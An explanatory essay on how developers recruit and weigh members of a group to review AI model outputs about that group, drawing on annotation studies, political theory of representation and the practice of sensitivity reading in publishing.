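# Choosing and weighting group members as reviewers of what AI models say about their group

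## How model outputs about a group are reviewed

Developers and researchers often ask members of a group to judge whether an AI model's outputs portray that group accurately and fairly. The group may share a disability, a region, a religion or an ethnicity. The practice resembles sensitivity reading in publishing, where an author or publisher asks someone from a group to check a manuscript that portrays it. It also borrows from data annotation, in which people label text and images so that software can learn from the labels. Anyone who runs such a review has to decide who should review the outputs and what to do when reviewers disagree.

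Model outputs about a group include plain descriptions, stories and images. In *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), members of communities that straddle national borders scored model answers about their own community against reference cards. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), blind and low-vision people heard descriptions of AI-made pictures of objects from their own culture, then said whether each picture could represent the object or should never be shown. *Back to the Communities* (2025) reports a similar exercise with pictures of scenes such as a birthday party in a given country.

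A model's advice can be about a group without mentioning it. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models for help with everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. When the user disclosed autism, the models more often recommended avoiding parties, confrontations or dates. Each answer looks harmless by itself, so the pattern is visible only when the two sets of answers are compared. The team also interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found the cautious advice affirming while others found it infantilizing.

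Even the term for a group can be disputed. *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* describes how defenders of "person with autism" want to put the person before the disability, while many activists prefer "autistic person" because they think separating the two implies a defect.

### From prompt to verdict

A review begins with a prompt, the text that someone enters into the model. The prompt and the model's output together make one item. A reviewer (also called an annotator, rater or labeller in research papers) is a person who judges items. Reviewers who belong to the group an item is about are in-group reviewers, and all others are out-group reviewers. A rating is a reviewer's recorded judgement of one item, which can be a yes or no, a number on a scale, or a marked phrase with a comment.

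Aggregation combines several people's ratings of the same item into one verdict or score. The most familiar rule for doing this is majority vote, which keeps the most common rating and discards the rest.

The verdict can then become a label in a benchmark (a fixed test on which developers compare models) or part of a published score. It can also help train a filter, a second program that blocks or flags outputs, or serve as a training signal so that the model itself produces more of what reviewers approved. A bad benchmark label misleads people who read the results, while a bad training signal changes the answers that later users get.

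### Stories set in India

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) carried out a large review of this kind, using stories that models wrote about Indian places and people. To decide what would count as a fault, they first showed stories by OpenAI's GPT-4 to 24 people at an Indian academic institution, nine in focus groups and 15 individually, and asked them to highlight whatever misrepresented their culture. One participant objected to a story in which a South Indian household wakes to filter coffee, because many people there prefer tea. Another story gave a temple priest a Christian title and name, Father Thomas.

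The researchers, all of whom live or have long lived in India, sorted these comments into seven categories: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, linguistic errors and logical errors. Group members supplied the complaints, but the researchers decided how to categorize them, discussing their differences of interpretation until they agreed.

The team hired a separate group of 108 reviewers from 71 cities, towns and villages through AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. All were natives of the region and native speakers of the language they judged. After an hour of training, each reviewer received five stories of about 1,000 words each, set in a place they knew well. The stories came from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The reviewers marked faulty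 passages, assigned each one to a category and explained the problem.

Reviewers marked 2,925 passages in 540 stories, an average of 5.42 per story, and found something wrong in 88% of the stories. Faults were about four times as frequent in languages with little online text, such as Odia and Sindhi, as in English, and language errors accounted for much of the difference. Stories set in towns and villages of under 100,000 people also had more faults than stories set in big cities.

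A story can have few faults because it includes few cultural details that could be wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults per story, 3.5, but it also used the fewest culturally specific items, such as foods, garments and rituals. It used about 46 per story, compared with 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 3.9 faults.

One gap in the design is that each story had only one reviewer. The 108 reviewers each read five tailored stories, 540 in total, so the study could not aggregate reviews or measure disagreement. The 88% is the share of stories in which one local person, looking for faults, found at least one. A second opinion would hardly matter for a slip like Father Thomas, but it might for filter coffee, because a neighbour who drinks it every morning could see no cliché in it.

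Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked passages into a benchmark of 1,683 questions. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked them. The models answered about 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages, so they often had the knowledge and still got the story wrong. The questions were written to have a single right answer, but when two people checked the same question, they agreed on whether it had one only 68.5% of the time.

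### Several reviewers, one item

When more than one person rates an item, how their ratings are combined matters. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a person with a different kind of disability. For each story, they asked 15 to 18 reviewers with that disability, 110 in all, to mark ableist wording, meaning wording that treats disabled people as lesser. Agreement was low as measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The panel for the autism story scored 0.18, and the highest-scoring panel, for intellectual and learning disabilities, scored 0.40.

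Smith and colleagues kept every phrase that at least two reviewers had flagged for a similar reason, rather than taking a majority vote. For example, in one line a blind character feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. In the study's second survey, 33% of participants called the line ableist, so a two-person threshold would flag it but a majority vote would not.

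Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) used majority vote in *AUTALIC* to label 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit. People wrote these sentences, not models, but the labelling works the same way. Three reviewers rated each sentence. About 14% of the individual ratings were "ableist", but only 10% of the sentences received that label by majority vote. The team also published the individual ratings, so others can apply a different rule.

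Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded reports on AI models from 0 to 3 for the detail they gave on seven topics, including bias and stereotypes. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third parties' reports. Developers' reporting on bias has also become sparser over time.

### Why an ordinary pool of reviewers fails

The Indian study and the disability study both went looking for members of the group. A good deal of labelling draws instead on a general pool of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Suppose a group makes up 10% of such a pool and the platform assigns five reviewers to each item at random. Each reviewer has a 0.9 chance of being out-group, so the chance that all five are is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The same reasoning gives the other cases:

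| In-group reviewers among the five | Share of items |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% |
| Two | 7.3% |
| Three or more (a majority) | 0.9% |

Most items have no reviewer from the group, and fewer than one in a hundred have a majority of reviewers from the group. When only one of the five reviewers belongs to the group, that person's rating decides a yes-or-no majority vote only if the other four split evenly.

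With 15 reviewers per item, the share of items that no group member sees falls to 21%, but the share with an in-group majority also falls, to about one in 30,000. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating genuine disagreement from careless rating. Its simulations varied the minority's share of the pool from 10% to 50% and the number of reviewers per item from 3 to 15. The method needed more ratings to recover the minority's opinions when the minority was smaller.

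In some real pools, the group makes up less than ten per cent of reviewers. According to *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), the reviewers behind SBIC, a dataset of online posts with judgements of their offensiveness, were 82% White and 4% Black. If five reviewers were drawn at random from that pool for each post, more than four in five posts would have no Black reviewer.

The choice of reviewers matters because people rate differently. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which collected ratings of posts about eight identity groups, found significant differences between in-group and out-group reviewers. Some of these differences may be surprising. For example, out-group reviewers were more likely than in-group reviewers to call posts targeting Black people extremely harmful.

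*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for people who build datasets, warns that reviewers "are not interchangeable" and asks which perspectives, if any, the builders mean to privilege. Recruiting a more diverse pool is only a partial solution because, as *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out, majority vote still discards minority ratings, however careful the sampling. A developer can deliberately recruit group members or choose whose ratings carry weight. In jury learning, for example, the developer chooses the make-up of a panel, and a model predicts that panel's verdict.

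### A cure for autism

Even a panel made up entirely of group members has to deal with disagreements among them. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot, "Should we look for a cure for autism?" It answers that most autistic people do not want one, that autism is a difference and not a disease, and that the money would do more good in support and services. The developer asks a panel of autistic reviewers whether this answer is acceptable. Most approve it. One rejects it because it brushes aside autistic people who would welcome a cure, and another because it treats the question as worth discussing. A tally would count both simply as rejections, although the two reviewers want opposite changes.

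Real autistic people disagree about whether they want a cure, though not evenly. Autistic Not Weird, the website of the autistic advocate Chris Bonnello, ran an online survey in late 2021 that drew 7,491 autistic respondents. Fewer than 10% wanted a cure for their own autism and more than 80% did not. Among non-autistic parents and caregivers, 26% wanted a cure for their relative and 52% opposed one. The survey spread through social media and word of mouth, so the percentages describe those who answered, not autistic people at large, and anyone unable to fill in an online form is missing. Of the autistic respondents who wanted a cure, 13% had learning disabilities, compared with 7% of all autistic respondents, which hints at a subgroup that may judge differently from the rest.

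*Whose Expertise Is It?*, a survey published in 2017, found the same gap between autistic and non-autistic people. Autistic participants rated the importance of finding a cure at −1.28 on average, and non-autistic participants rated it at 0.20, where higher numbers mean more important. The written comments are harder to classify. One respondent did not see autism as a disease that needs a cure, but would not deny others a cure if one appeared. In *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals*, by contrast, a respondent feared that the mere idea of a curable disease would increase stigma.

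A small panel of group members can miss a minority view within the group. If one autistic person in ten wants a cure, a random panel of five autistic reviewers will include no such person 59% of the time. The panel may then look unanimous, and the developer will not learn that autistic people disagree about a cure. Asking a spokesperson, one person or organisation that judges on behalf of the group, would carry the same risk, since a single verdict doesn't show disagreement within the group.

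Instructions can also prescribe a view of disability before anyone rates. Rizvi and colleagues defined ableism for their reviewers as often resting on the assumption that disabled people need to be "fixed". *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) goes further. It uses language models to label sentences and instructs them to avoid viewing autism as a "deficit to be cured". An autistic reviewer who wants a cure could not both follow that instruction and rate honestly.

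The weight that dissenters on the invented panel should get depends partly on whether the developer wanted them to share knowledge of the group, react as people the answer affects, or speak on behalf of others. Pluralistic alignment aims to build models that reflect the range of human values instead of a single preferred answer. That is a reason to keep the dissenters' objections on record, but the developer still has to decide which answer the next user gets.

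## What a group member's judgement counts as

One reviewer on the invented panel rejected a chatbot's answer about a cure for autism because it dismissed autistic people who would welcome one. How the developer should treat the rejection depends on why it asked for ratings. If the reviewer's job was to apply company policy, and the policy supports the answer, the reviewer made a mistake. If the developer wanted to learn what autistic people think, it should count the rejection as one more opinion and not try to correct it. If the developer promised the panel a say over what the chatbot tells people about autism, the rejection is closer to a vote.

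Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes these possibilities for reviewers whose ratings train language models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning with human feedback), reviewers compare a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that this program scores highly. Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear what they take the reviewers' judgements to be, although most choices in the design of a review depend on it.

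### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three roles for reviewers. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide, give evidence, or hold authority over the decision. Evidence may concern facts or a community's beliefs and preferences, which the table separates because they call for very different panels.

| Role | What "representative" means | Whom to choose | What agreement between reviewers shows | When the developer may overrule them |
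|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Judges as the developer would | People who match the developer's own labels | They have understood the developer | Whenever it disagrees |
| Evidence about facts | Covers the relevant range of experience | People with experience or expertise | They are probably tracking something real | When it has better evidence |
| Evidence about the group's views | Mirrors the make-up of the group | A cross-section of the group | How united the group is, not how good the reviewers are | Never about what the group thinks, though it may still act otherwise |
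| Authority | Stands for the people concerned | A random or representative draw | Nothing about quality | Only if the panel exceeds its remit |

The last column follows from the kind of reason a rating gives the developer. In the extension role, a rating gives no reason beyond the developer's own view, so the developer can correct it freely. A rating that counts as evidence gives the developer a reason to believe something, which it would be irrational to ignore. A rating with authority gives the developer a reason to act, even if the developer is not convinced.

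When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, they used reviewers' judgements as a stand-in for their own. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they were reluctant to hire anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The argument for this approach is that the company publishes the model, has an interest in how it talks, and should answer for the harm it does. If the company keeps every decision, everyone knows whom to blame. Coyne finds this argument persuasive for tone and style. It is weaker for descriptions of a minority, because a few employees would then decide what a great many users are told about people the employees may never have met.

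For evidence about facts, a larger panel helps only if its members are right more often than not. Suppose each reviewer, judging independently, is right about an item 70% of the time. The majority of a panel of five is then right 84% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 95%. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains why agreement can be a good sign. But if most reviewers tend to overlook the fault in an item, so that each is right only 40% of the time, adding similar reviewers makes the verdict worse, because the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of fifteen 21%.

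A panel that gives evidence about the group's views works like an opinion poll. Fewer than one in ten autistic respondents to the Autistic Not Weird survey wanted a cure, so a panel that split nine to one on the question might be representing the group accurately. A low agreement score would be no reason to retrain the dissenter, and reporting only a yes or no would leave out the split, which is the panel's finding. After learning what the group thinks, the developer still has to work out what its chatbot should say.

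A panel with authority resembles what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". It can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. No single reviewer has this standing. Coyne suggests that a panel can acquire it if chance or careful sampling makes it representative of the general population, and if the developer has consented to comply, at least implicitly in how it set up the task. The argument for giving a panel this power is roughly that evidence can't settle some questions about outputs, the answers affect many people, letting a few designers decide would be elitist, and a representative panel is a fairer way to decide.

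That argument fits a panel of the general public better than a panel of one group. A random sample of autistic people can represent autistic people, but random selection does not settle whether autistic people should decide what a chatbot tells everyone else about autism.

To choose a role, Coyne asks what would make a rating right. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a developer needs evidence about facts. Whether a word is offensive depends on what some community thinks, so the developer needs evidence about that community's views. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing independent settles the matter, the developer has to decide or let others decide. One answer can raise all of these questions. The chatbot's statement that most autistic people do not want a cure can be checked with a survey, but people dispute its statement that autism is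 a difference and not a disease partly because their values differ. Coyne therefore recommends splitting a review into separate questions, each with its own reviewers and rules.

### Claiming a group's authority while keeping control

Coyne describes three ways developers get the roles wrong. One is *self-defeat*, where parts of a review work against each other. For example, a developer might recruit people for the range of harms they have experienced and then average their ratings, which erases that range. In a mild case from Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, the company let reviewers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, where its own opinions could influence theirs.

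*Fragmentation* comes from vague instructions. OpenAI told the InstructGPT reviewers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One reviewer could take that as a question about company policy, another as a question about public opinion and a third as a request for a personal view. Their ratings would differ even if they agreed about everything in the output. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why agreement between reviewers is so often low. More specific questions, such as "Which best fits company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", help by making clear which kind of judgement is wanted.

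*Misattribution* is the failure that matters most when a group's name is attached to the result. A developer might announce that disabled reviewers approved its model when it had written the definition of ableism itself, trained the reviewers on its own worked examples, dismissed those who kept departing from them and reserved the right to reverse any rating. The announcement would suggest that disabled people had made the developer's decision. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from the ethics of technology. Responsibility for any harm appears to pass to the reviewers while the developer keeps control.

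Coyne thinks authority and extension cannot be combined, because any device that keeps reviewers in line with the developer removes the independence their authority rests on. Evidence and authority can go together. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of juries, whose verdicts deserve compliance both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts select them at random. Any claim that a panel has authority can be checked by asking whether the panel has ever forced a change the developer did not want. A developer that would never accept such a change is taking advice, as an author does from a sensitivity reader whose suggestions the author may decline. This is acceptable if the developer describes it as advice.

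### What members notice and outsiders miss

The case for asking group members for evidence usually starts from standpoint epistemology, a family of views about how a person's place in society affects what that person can know. In outline, it runs:

1. For some truths, a person's social identity affects whether that person is in a position to know them. Toole (2019), in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, calls this the situated knowledge thesis.
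2. Marginalized people have an advantage in learning some of these truths.
3. People who do research should take this into account.

This justifies a review panel only if the item under review depends on a truth of this kind and the people on the panel have learned it.

A 1993 episode in the US Senate illustrates the argument. Senator Jesse Helms attached to a bill an amendment renewing the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that featured the Confederate flag. According to Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the amendment would have passed unnoticed if Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, had not argued against it so forcefully that enough colleagues changed their votes to kill it. She saw what the other senators had missed, but her vote counted for no more than theirs. She prevailed because they could assess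 what she told them, so the episode supports treating members' judgements as evidence more than it supports giving members authority.

The last premise is the weakest. Most standpoint theorists deny that membership brings knowledge automatically. They hold that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting critically on their situation, often with others who share it, and some think outsiders can achieve it too. Members can also absorb society's dominant view of their own group. A disabled reviewer who has never questioned the idea that disability is a personal tragedy may approve a story that another disabled reviewer finds insulting. Membership is therefore a reason to expect relevant knowledge but doesn't guarantee it, and a developer can look for further signs of it, such as an explanation that others can check.

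A second criticism concerns how developers use group members' knowledge. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole define deference as recognizing that someone else is better placed to investigate or answer a question and then accepting that person's judgement as one's own. They connect recent calls for deference to an old objection, that standpoint epistemology wrongly treats differences between people as fixed. A developer can take members' ratings seriously as evidence without deferring in this sense, by weighing them against other evidence.

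Pearlman and Williams defend a stronger duty. They argue that people have a prima facie duty to defer to marginalized people's testimony, meaning a duty that holds unless something defeats it. Someone who does not believe the testimony may still have to act on it, so a developer that fails to see why a phrase is demeaning could be obliged to remove it. On this view, testimony binds the developer much as an authority's decision would, although the person testifying represents nobody else. The argument is most plausible for easy changes that prevent a harm the reviewer has experienced. It is less useful when two marginalized reviewers report opposite harms from the same sentence, as the two dissenters about a cure might.

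### When members should represent members

Mansbridge asked whether disadvantaged groups need legislators from their own ranks, an arrangement political theorists call descriptive representation. Most theorists had dismissed the idea. One standard objection was that nobody could say which groups should qualify, or why women should but left-handers or redheads should not.

Mansbridge answers by separating two functions of a legislature. In *deliberation*, legislators try to understand an issue and find out whose interests conflict. In *aggregation*, they settle a conflict by counting votes. Left-handers should have a voice in deliberation when their experience bears on the decision, as it would for the design of surgical instruments. For aggregation they need someone to vote for their interests, and a right-handed legislator who fears losing the next election will do that well enough.

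Neither part of Mansbridge's argument fully applies to reviewing. Reviewers who rate items alone are not deliberating, so a developer gets few of the benefits Mansbridge describes unless reviewers can talk to one another and explain themselves to the people who will act on their ratings. Mansbridge's reassurance about outsiders also fails, because a group cannot vote out a careless out-group reviewer or a developer.

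In theory, deliberation needs only one member of a group to present a perspective, but Mansbridge gives several practical reasons for wanting more. Members develop ideas together, speak more freely when they are not alone, can spread out over the committees where the real work happens, and disagree with one another. For example, William Gray and George Crockett were both Black members of Congress in the 1980s. Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. Having both men in Congress represented Black Americans better than having only one would have.

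The need for members is greatest where distrust hampers communication between the group and outsiders, and where the group's interests are still "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates have not yet taken positions on them. Distrust differs from group to group. Mansbridge cites one study in which Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black representative than a White one, and another in which women were no more likely to contact a woman representative than a man. By the same reasoning, a developer would gain most from having group members as reviewers when a new kind of output raises questions that no guideline covers, and less when the developer only needs someone to apply a settled list of slurs.

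Having group members in office has two further benefits that don't depend on better judgement. It shows that a group others once dismissed is able to govern, and it can give the group more reason to regard the institution as legitimate. A developer could therefore have grounds to appoint in-group reviewers even if their ratings were the same as everyone else's. It is doubtful, though, that a few anonymous, hourly paid reviewers could produce these benefits, which depend on the public seeing who decides.

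Mansbridge sees the most serious drawback as essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential identity that nobody outside the group has. Another drawback is that voters may assume a representative who resembles them is serving them, and stop checking. Similarly, a developer may see the right identities on a review panel and stop reading the comments.

In *["A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited]*, published in 2023, Mansbridge kept most of this argument but conceded an exception.

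Mansbridge (2023) accepts that members of a people should always represent it when a treaty gives that people a specific right to representation, as with some Indigenous peoples, provided that the treaty does not override human rights. The right rests on the agreement and the injustice behind it, so nobody has to show that members judge better. Coyne's authority role lacks this kind of basis when the panel comes from a single group. Few developers have made a comparable agreement with the groups their models describe.

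### Spokespersons whom nobody elected

In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin studies informal political representatives, people who speak or act for a group on public matters although no formal procedure, such as an election or a treaty, chose them. An audience makes someone such a representative by attributing the person's statements to the group, treating the person as a credible source on what the group wants, relying on that testimony, or inviting the person to stand in for the group. A developer that asks one Deaf employee whether "the Deaf community" would accept an output does several of these things at once.

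A person can end up speaking for a group without agreeing to the role or even knowing about it. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021) discusses Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica but whose classmates treat her as speaking for Black American students. They know about her upbringing and are at fault for ignoring it. Her words still shape what they believe about Black Americans, so the mistake affects people who never met her. A reviewer who thought they were giving a personal opinion can be in the same position if a report presents their rating as the group's view.

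Salkin sets four conditions that an audience should meet before it treats someone as a spokesperson. It must be reasonable to believe that the person knows enough, the person must be willing, the group must have authorized the person or be disposed to do so, and any standing presumption against the arrangement must have been answered. Salkin acknowledges that these conditions are hard to satisfy. A developer that recruits five strangers through an online platform will rarely have the group's authorization, but it can avoid the problem by treating their ratings as evidence from five individuals.

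Authorization matters most for concessions, because only a representative authorized by the group can give something up on its behalf, for example by agreeing that a disputed term is acceptable from now on. This limit also applies to a community lead designated by the developer rather than the community. According to Salkin, people who speak for an oppressed group also owe it to those they represent to consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement can hardly consult them or be open with them.

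The philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò worries about who gets asked to speak for a group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls a journalist who offered to hand over a story to him because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he had not lived through what the story described either. He was a tenure-track professor whose parents had entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers. The advantages that separated him from the people in the story had also put him on the phone with the journalist.

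Táíwò objects to deference as a default, though he does not dispute the three claims of standpoint epistemology. Schools, immigration rules and employers filter who reaches the rooms where decisions are made, so the group members who get there differ systematically from those who do not. If everyone in the room then defers to the members present, the group's most advantaged people gain control of its agenda, which Táíwò calls elite capture. Online recruitment also filters people, since 44% of the world's population had no internet access when Táíwò wrote.

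Deferring also lets people escape responsibility. The misattributing developer in Coyne's account pretends to hand over a decision but keeps it. The deferrer in Táíwò's account does hand it over, then feels excused from thinking about the result. In both cases, a reviewer takes the blame for a choice the developer could have examined.

Táíwò grants that even an advantaged member may know more than anyone else in the room, and that deference often improves on what came before, but he objects to taking the room itself as given. He prefers the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city changed its supply in 2014. State officials insisted that the water was safe. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, distributed sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the official report was wrong. Because of their position, they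 knew where to look, and the tests gave them proof that officials could not dismiss. A review modelled on this example would let group members choose what to investigate instead of only rating the items that a developer sends them. It would cost more, and questions of meaning or respect may have no equivalent of a laboratory test.

### Women in a religious community

The arguments so far don't settle how much say a group should have over its own description when the description covers how some members treat others. In another invented item, a user asks a chatbot what life is like for women in a small, strict religious community. The chatbot answers that only men lead worship, that women regard their role as an honour, that members are free to leave, and that men's and women's roles are different but equal. A male elder and a woman who belongs to the community both approve the whole answer.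 A woman who left rejects it because her family has not spoken to her since.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, raise three objections to accuracy as a standard, which apply to asking reviewers whether an answer is accurate. First, an accurate picture can reinforce an unjust situation. Safiya Noble, a scholar of search engines, found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women, which roughly matched the US workforce but also strengthened the association. Second, accuracy leaves open who has the authority to judge it. Developers can invite a community to take part and still control who participates, what they may discuss and whether anything changes. Third, there may be no stable version of the group to compare a description with, because its members dispute its boundaries and meaning.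 A developer that averages their views creates an official description, which powerful members can then press others to fit.

All of these objections apply to the invented answer. Even if most women in the community call their role an honour, repeating that without comment could make their exclusion from leadership look natural. The elder and the former member each have a claim to know what the community is like, and there is no neutral answer to whether the former member still belongs to it.

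Engelmann and Susser would replace accuracy with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", under which social arrangements should let all adult members of society interact as peers. This requires that each person have enough material resources and that institutionalized norms not systematically devalue some categories of people. Fraser applies the standard both between and within groups. Between groups, prevailing norms should not lower one group's standing relative to another's, as marriage laws do when they exclude same-sex couples. Within a group, the practices for which it seeks recognition should not subordinate some of its members. A religious minority that seeks recognition for practices that undermine women's equal standing fails this second test, no matter how badly the majority treats it.

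The test applies to the chatbot's answers in both directions. An answer that portrayed the community's women as helpless and its men as tyrants could lower the standing of both among outsiders. An answer that hid what members lose by leaving, because the elders preferred it hidden, would serve the men's position and harm the women. The elder's approval therefore cannot settle whether an answer passes the test, even if he speaks for most members.

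There are good arguments in defence of accuracy. If the chatbot says that members can leave freely and they cannot, the sentence is wrong whatever its effect on status. Engelmann and Susser agree that inaccuracy is a useful warning sign, and that any deliberate departure from the facts would have to be weighed against reliability and trust. Fraser's test also suits laws and institutions better than sentences. A state that exempts a community's practice from a law endorses the practice in a way that a chatbot describing it does not. Fraser also denies that any metric or algorithm could apply the standard, which calls for public argument, but a developer cannot wait for that argument to finish before its model answers users. The test is therefore more useful for raising objections to a draft than for scoring it.

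Political philosophers have debated such cases, which they call "minorities within minorities", since the 1990s. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, first published in 1997, Susan Moller Okin warned that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen the men who control those groups. Much of that control happens at home, where outsiders do not see it, and the leaders who negotiate for a group are often older men. Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any such negotiation, since older women may have a stake in the existing order. On that view, a panel of elders does not represent the community, even if it includes one respected older woman.

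In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Chandran Kukathas also rejects group rights, but holds that people are free to associate on illiberal terms and that outsiders should not remake their communities, so long as members may leave. Leslie Green replied to arguments of this kind in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994). Green argues that people do not join a religion or culture as they join a club, and that leaving may mean losing their family, their friends and their understanding of the world. In Green's view, a formal right to leave does not make up for mistreatment of those who stay, so a minority that demands protection from the majority owes protection to its own dissenters.

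Kukathas's position gives the elder little support. It protects the community from interference in how its members live, but a chatbot that tells an outsider what members lose by leaving does not stop anyone from worshipping, marrying or raising children as before. The argument also depends on members being able to leave, so the former member's evidence about leaving is especially relevant.

The strongest reply to Okin comes from religious women. Azizah al-Hibri, a legal scholar who wrote one of the published responses to Okin's essay, objected that Okin looked at such women from outside and neglected their own ways of interpreting their traditions. The woman who stayed and approved the answer deserves the same respect for her own interpretation. A developer that explains away her rating as the product of her upbringing, while taking the former member's at face value, is deciding in advance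 which women count instead of collecting evidence about what women in the community think. Former members are also limited as witnesses, because they may remember a community that has since changed and because the people most hurt by it are more likely to leave.

The developer also can't assume that women who stay are free to criticize. Salkin allows that an outsider may speak for a group when its members would risk serious harm by speaking for it themselves, or when they ask an outsider to do so. A researcher who has interviewed women in the community confidentially might then give better evidence than a member whose rating the elders could trace.

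Coyne's advice to split the review helps here because the four statements in the answer need different reviewers. Any well-informed member or former member can confirm that only men lead worship. To find out whether women regard their role as an honour, the developer needs private answers from a range of women, not the elder's opinion of what they think. On whether members are free to leave, people who left know best what happened to them, and people who stayed can report whether the rules have changed since they left.

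The elder and the former member could agree on every fact about the community and still disagree about the remaining claim, "different but equal". Neither has the authority to settle it for the other, and a majority vote would have no authority either if men, or members in good standing, dominated the panel. If the developer keeps the sentence, it should treat that as its own decision and not cite the community's approval.

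## How publishers choose and use sensitivity readers

Sensitivity readers check unpublished manuscripts for stereotypes, mistakes and careless wording, and advise the author. When a reader objects to a sentence about their own group, the author usually decides what to do. Some publishers call these readers "authenticity readers" or "cultural experts". Publishers have been choosing them, and hearing them disagree, for about ten years.

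Sensitivity reading began in American children's and young-adult publishing. Authors found readers informally before the practice had a name. Many gay men read Becky Albertalli's *Simon vs. the Homo Sapiens Agenda*, a novel about a closeted teenager, before she had heard the term "sensitivity reader". According to Literary Hub's *On the Use of Sensitivity Readers in Publishing*, the practice became more familiar after the campaign group We Need Diverse Books started in 2014, and large lists of readers for hire appeared in 2016.

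It is hard to say how common sensitivity reads are, because the evidence comes mostly from people in the trade rather than counts. Paoletta (2026), in *The Rise of the Sensitivity Reader*, cites a New York Times report that sensitivity reads are practically routine in children's publishing, and notes that the romance imprint Harlequin has readers on its permanent staff. Paoletta sees little evidence that publishers outside a few imprints require a read for every book. A London literary agent quoted by the NZ Herald said authors had started to request reads themselves. The British publisher Swift Press uses sensitivity readers only if an author asks.

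### From directory to report

Authors and publishers often find a reader through an online directory. The novelist Justina Ireland created the best known, Writing in the Margins, which listed 223 readers in 2018 (Figueras, 2018, *Getting it Right*). Later services include Salt and Sage, where customers can browse profiles by ethnicity, religion or experiences such as time in a mental hospital, according to a hostile article in The Spectator Australia. Another is Writing Diversely, whose founder, Renee Harleston, got started by joining Ireland's list. The children's publisher Lee & Low instead asks its contacts in a culture to help it find someone suited to the book, and sometimes consults that person before buying the manuscript.

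In an interview with Publishers Weekly, Harleston tells authors to look for the sensitivity reader who most closely matches a character's identity, and to ask about work, education and hobbies that might add to the reader's knowledge. Cárdenas (2018), in *Working with Authenticity Readers*, advises Penguin Random House's authors to find someone with both lived experience and an academic background, who can therefore recognize harmful patterns from older books.

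A reader chosen by a broad label can be a poor match for a book. Paoletta imagines a Greek American reader, the child of professors from Athens, judging a novel's portrayal of a Greek diner owner's son in Michigan. The reader has never heard of the town the character's family came from and can offer little more than "I've never met a Greek named Harper". Working readers often set limits on what they will review. In *Sensitivity Reading or Kokemuslukeminen as an Ethical-Aesthetic Intervention in Finnish Youth Literature* (Leiwo, 2025), a white transgender reader said they would not feel comfortable commenting on trans women characters. One of Leiwo's interviewees thought a historian might know more than they did about transgender life in 1920s Germany.

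Sensitivity readers usually get a narrow brief. Lee & Low asks for comments on a particular subject, not on the whole book, and some readers look only at certain scenes or characters. But narrow questions can leave problems undetected. At a 2017 panel covered by Publishers Weekly, the novelist Kate Milford said that whenever she thought she knew what was wrong with a manuscript, the reader found problems she had not suspected. She advised authors not to start with a rigid list of questions.

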